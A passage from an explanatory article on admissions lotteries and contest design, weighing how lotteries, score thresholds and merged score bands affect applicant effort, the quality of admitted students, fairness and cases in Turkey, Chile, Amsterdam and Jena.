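| 6 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 7 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

Approving a fifth applicant doesn't lower quality, and it makes gambling less extreme. If weak applicants perform at 1 on average and strong ones at 2, the highest performance anyone aims for falls from 3 to 2.4. With six approved, weak applicants stop challenging strong ones, and from then on each extra approval only lowers quality. If applicants can't gamble, every extra approval lowers quality.

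### A lottery that makes people work harder

A lottery reduces effort only if the bar is low enough. When noise is small, Valvassori Bolgè recommends a lottery above a demanding bar even to an organiser who wants the most total effort. Suppose a place is worth 100, there are places for a fifth of a very large group of equally able applicants, and effort e costs e². If the best performers win, a fifth of applicants raise their effort to 10, where its cost equals the value of a place, and the rest stay out, so average effort is 2. If the organiser sets a bar of about 4.5 and draws lots among everyone who reaches it, a one-in-five chance of a place is worth 20, which is about what it costs to reach the bar. Everyone then takes part, and average effort is about 4.5.

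Either way, applicants' effort offsets the whole value of the places, leaving them no better off than if they had not applied. A college that adopted a lottery to ease the pressure on students could lose that benefit by raising the passing standard.

The reason for the lottery is also the opposite of Schwartz's. He would draw lots because colleges can't measure applicants precisely enough to rank them. But when measurement is imprecise, luck already weakens the incentive to make an effort, and a lottery would weaken it further. An organiser who wants effort therefore has a reason to avoid one.

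Some schemes set two score thresholds. They admit every applicant who scores above the upper one and hold a lottery for those between the two. Valvassori Bolgè finds that this can be best for a designer who takes effort as given and doesn't simply prefer higher or lower performers. If each applicant has one of two ability levels and adjusts their effort, the best rule has at most three steps. It may therefore also include a lottery between thresholds, even when the designer wants more effort.

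### Trading quality against effort

*Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* models applicants who either work hard or don't, and only those above a certain ability find hard work worthwhile. That cut-off determines both the average ability of those admitted and the total cost of effort, whatever mix of ranking and chance the college uses. The college can therefore rarely improve one without worsening the other.

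For example, suppose a very large college system has places for a fifth of applicants, and each place is worth 1,000. Hard work costs the ablest applicant almost nothing and the weakest 1,000, with the cost rising evenly in between. If only those who work hard can get in, 45 percent of applicants work hard, at an average cost of 100 per applicant, and the average admitted student is at the 78th percentile of ability. The system could instead admit 42 percent of those who work hard and 10 percent of the others. That halves the average cost, but the average admitted student is now at the 67th percentile. A pure lottery would reduce the cost to zero and put the average admitted student at the 50th percentile.

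A college that cares enough about applicants' effort should always add some randomness to admissions. One way is to deliberately misread results with a chosen probability, though it seems unlikely that a college would announce this.

### Worse matches and sharp edges

Krishna and colleagues count only what students gain. If able students learn more at better colleges, or society benefits more from teaching them there, random assignment causes a loss that their estimates leave out. The Turkish policy limits this loss by leaving the top 37 percent of students where they were. Students may also disagree about which college is best, and a lottery could then send two students to each other's favourite.

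*Balancing Selection Efficiency* cites Schripsema and colleagues (2014), who found that students admitted by lottery tended to perform worse than those admitted through a contest. Whether this counts against Schwartz depends on how high the bar was for entering the lottery, since he claims only that rankings are uninformative among applicants who are all excellent.

Categories also create edges. Suppose the authority merges the bottom 60 percent of scores in the first row of the ability table. Places in the merged group are worth 30 on average, and the next place up is worth 60. A student just above the edge spends 30 on effort, less than the 40 she would have spent without the merger. But if luck affects scores, one exam question could now halve the value of her place, so students near the edge would have a strong reason to keep cramming. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their results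 apply less well when scores are noisier.

In Schwartz's scheme, the edge is the bar for entering the lottery. Zwick points out in *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries* that nearly every proposal depends on deciding who is "qualified", and that most advocates would use a minimum test score. Students near that score would still have to compete on the test. Some advocates would also guarantee places to the most desirable candidates, which would add a second edge.

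### Effort that teaches something

Preparation can be useful because a student who crams for a mathematics exam may learn some mathematics. The 63 percent of Turkish students with merged scores would lose that benefit. Achievement fell under Chile's percent plan and with pass-fail medical exams, when students had less reason to study, which suggests that the loss can be real.

Krishna and colleagues accept that their model fits poorly where admission depends on school grades or other activities that are useful in themselves. They reply that even useful effort can be excessive, citing Bodoh-Creed and Hickman (2024), who found that most of the effort in American admissions is wasteful for most students. That finding supports reducing effort, but not reducing it to zero for more than half of applicants.

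### Fairness and lotteries in use

Many people object to leaving a young person's future to chance. An opinion piece in The Hill describes a common view among centrists and conservatives that admission lotteries attack the idea of merit. Schwartz accepts that nobody likes important events to depend on a roll of the dice, but argues that admission to selective colleges is already a gamble. He hopes an open lottery would make successful people more sympathetic to those who were less lucky. Merging scores may be easier to defend, because a higher score never leads to a worse expected place.

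Valvassori Bolgè reports that the University of Amsterdam chose an unweighted lottery for admission to medicine in 2026/27, and that the University of Jena in Germany uses one for places left over after a first round. Amsterdam's stated aims are equal opportunity and diversity, and do not include reducing cramming.

Schwartz proposed a trial in which a college would select from a random half of its applicants in the usual way and from the other half by lottery, then compare the academic performance of the students admitted each way. This would test whether the lottery admits weaker students. It would reveal little about effort, because applicants would have prepared for years without knowing which half they would be in.
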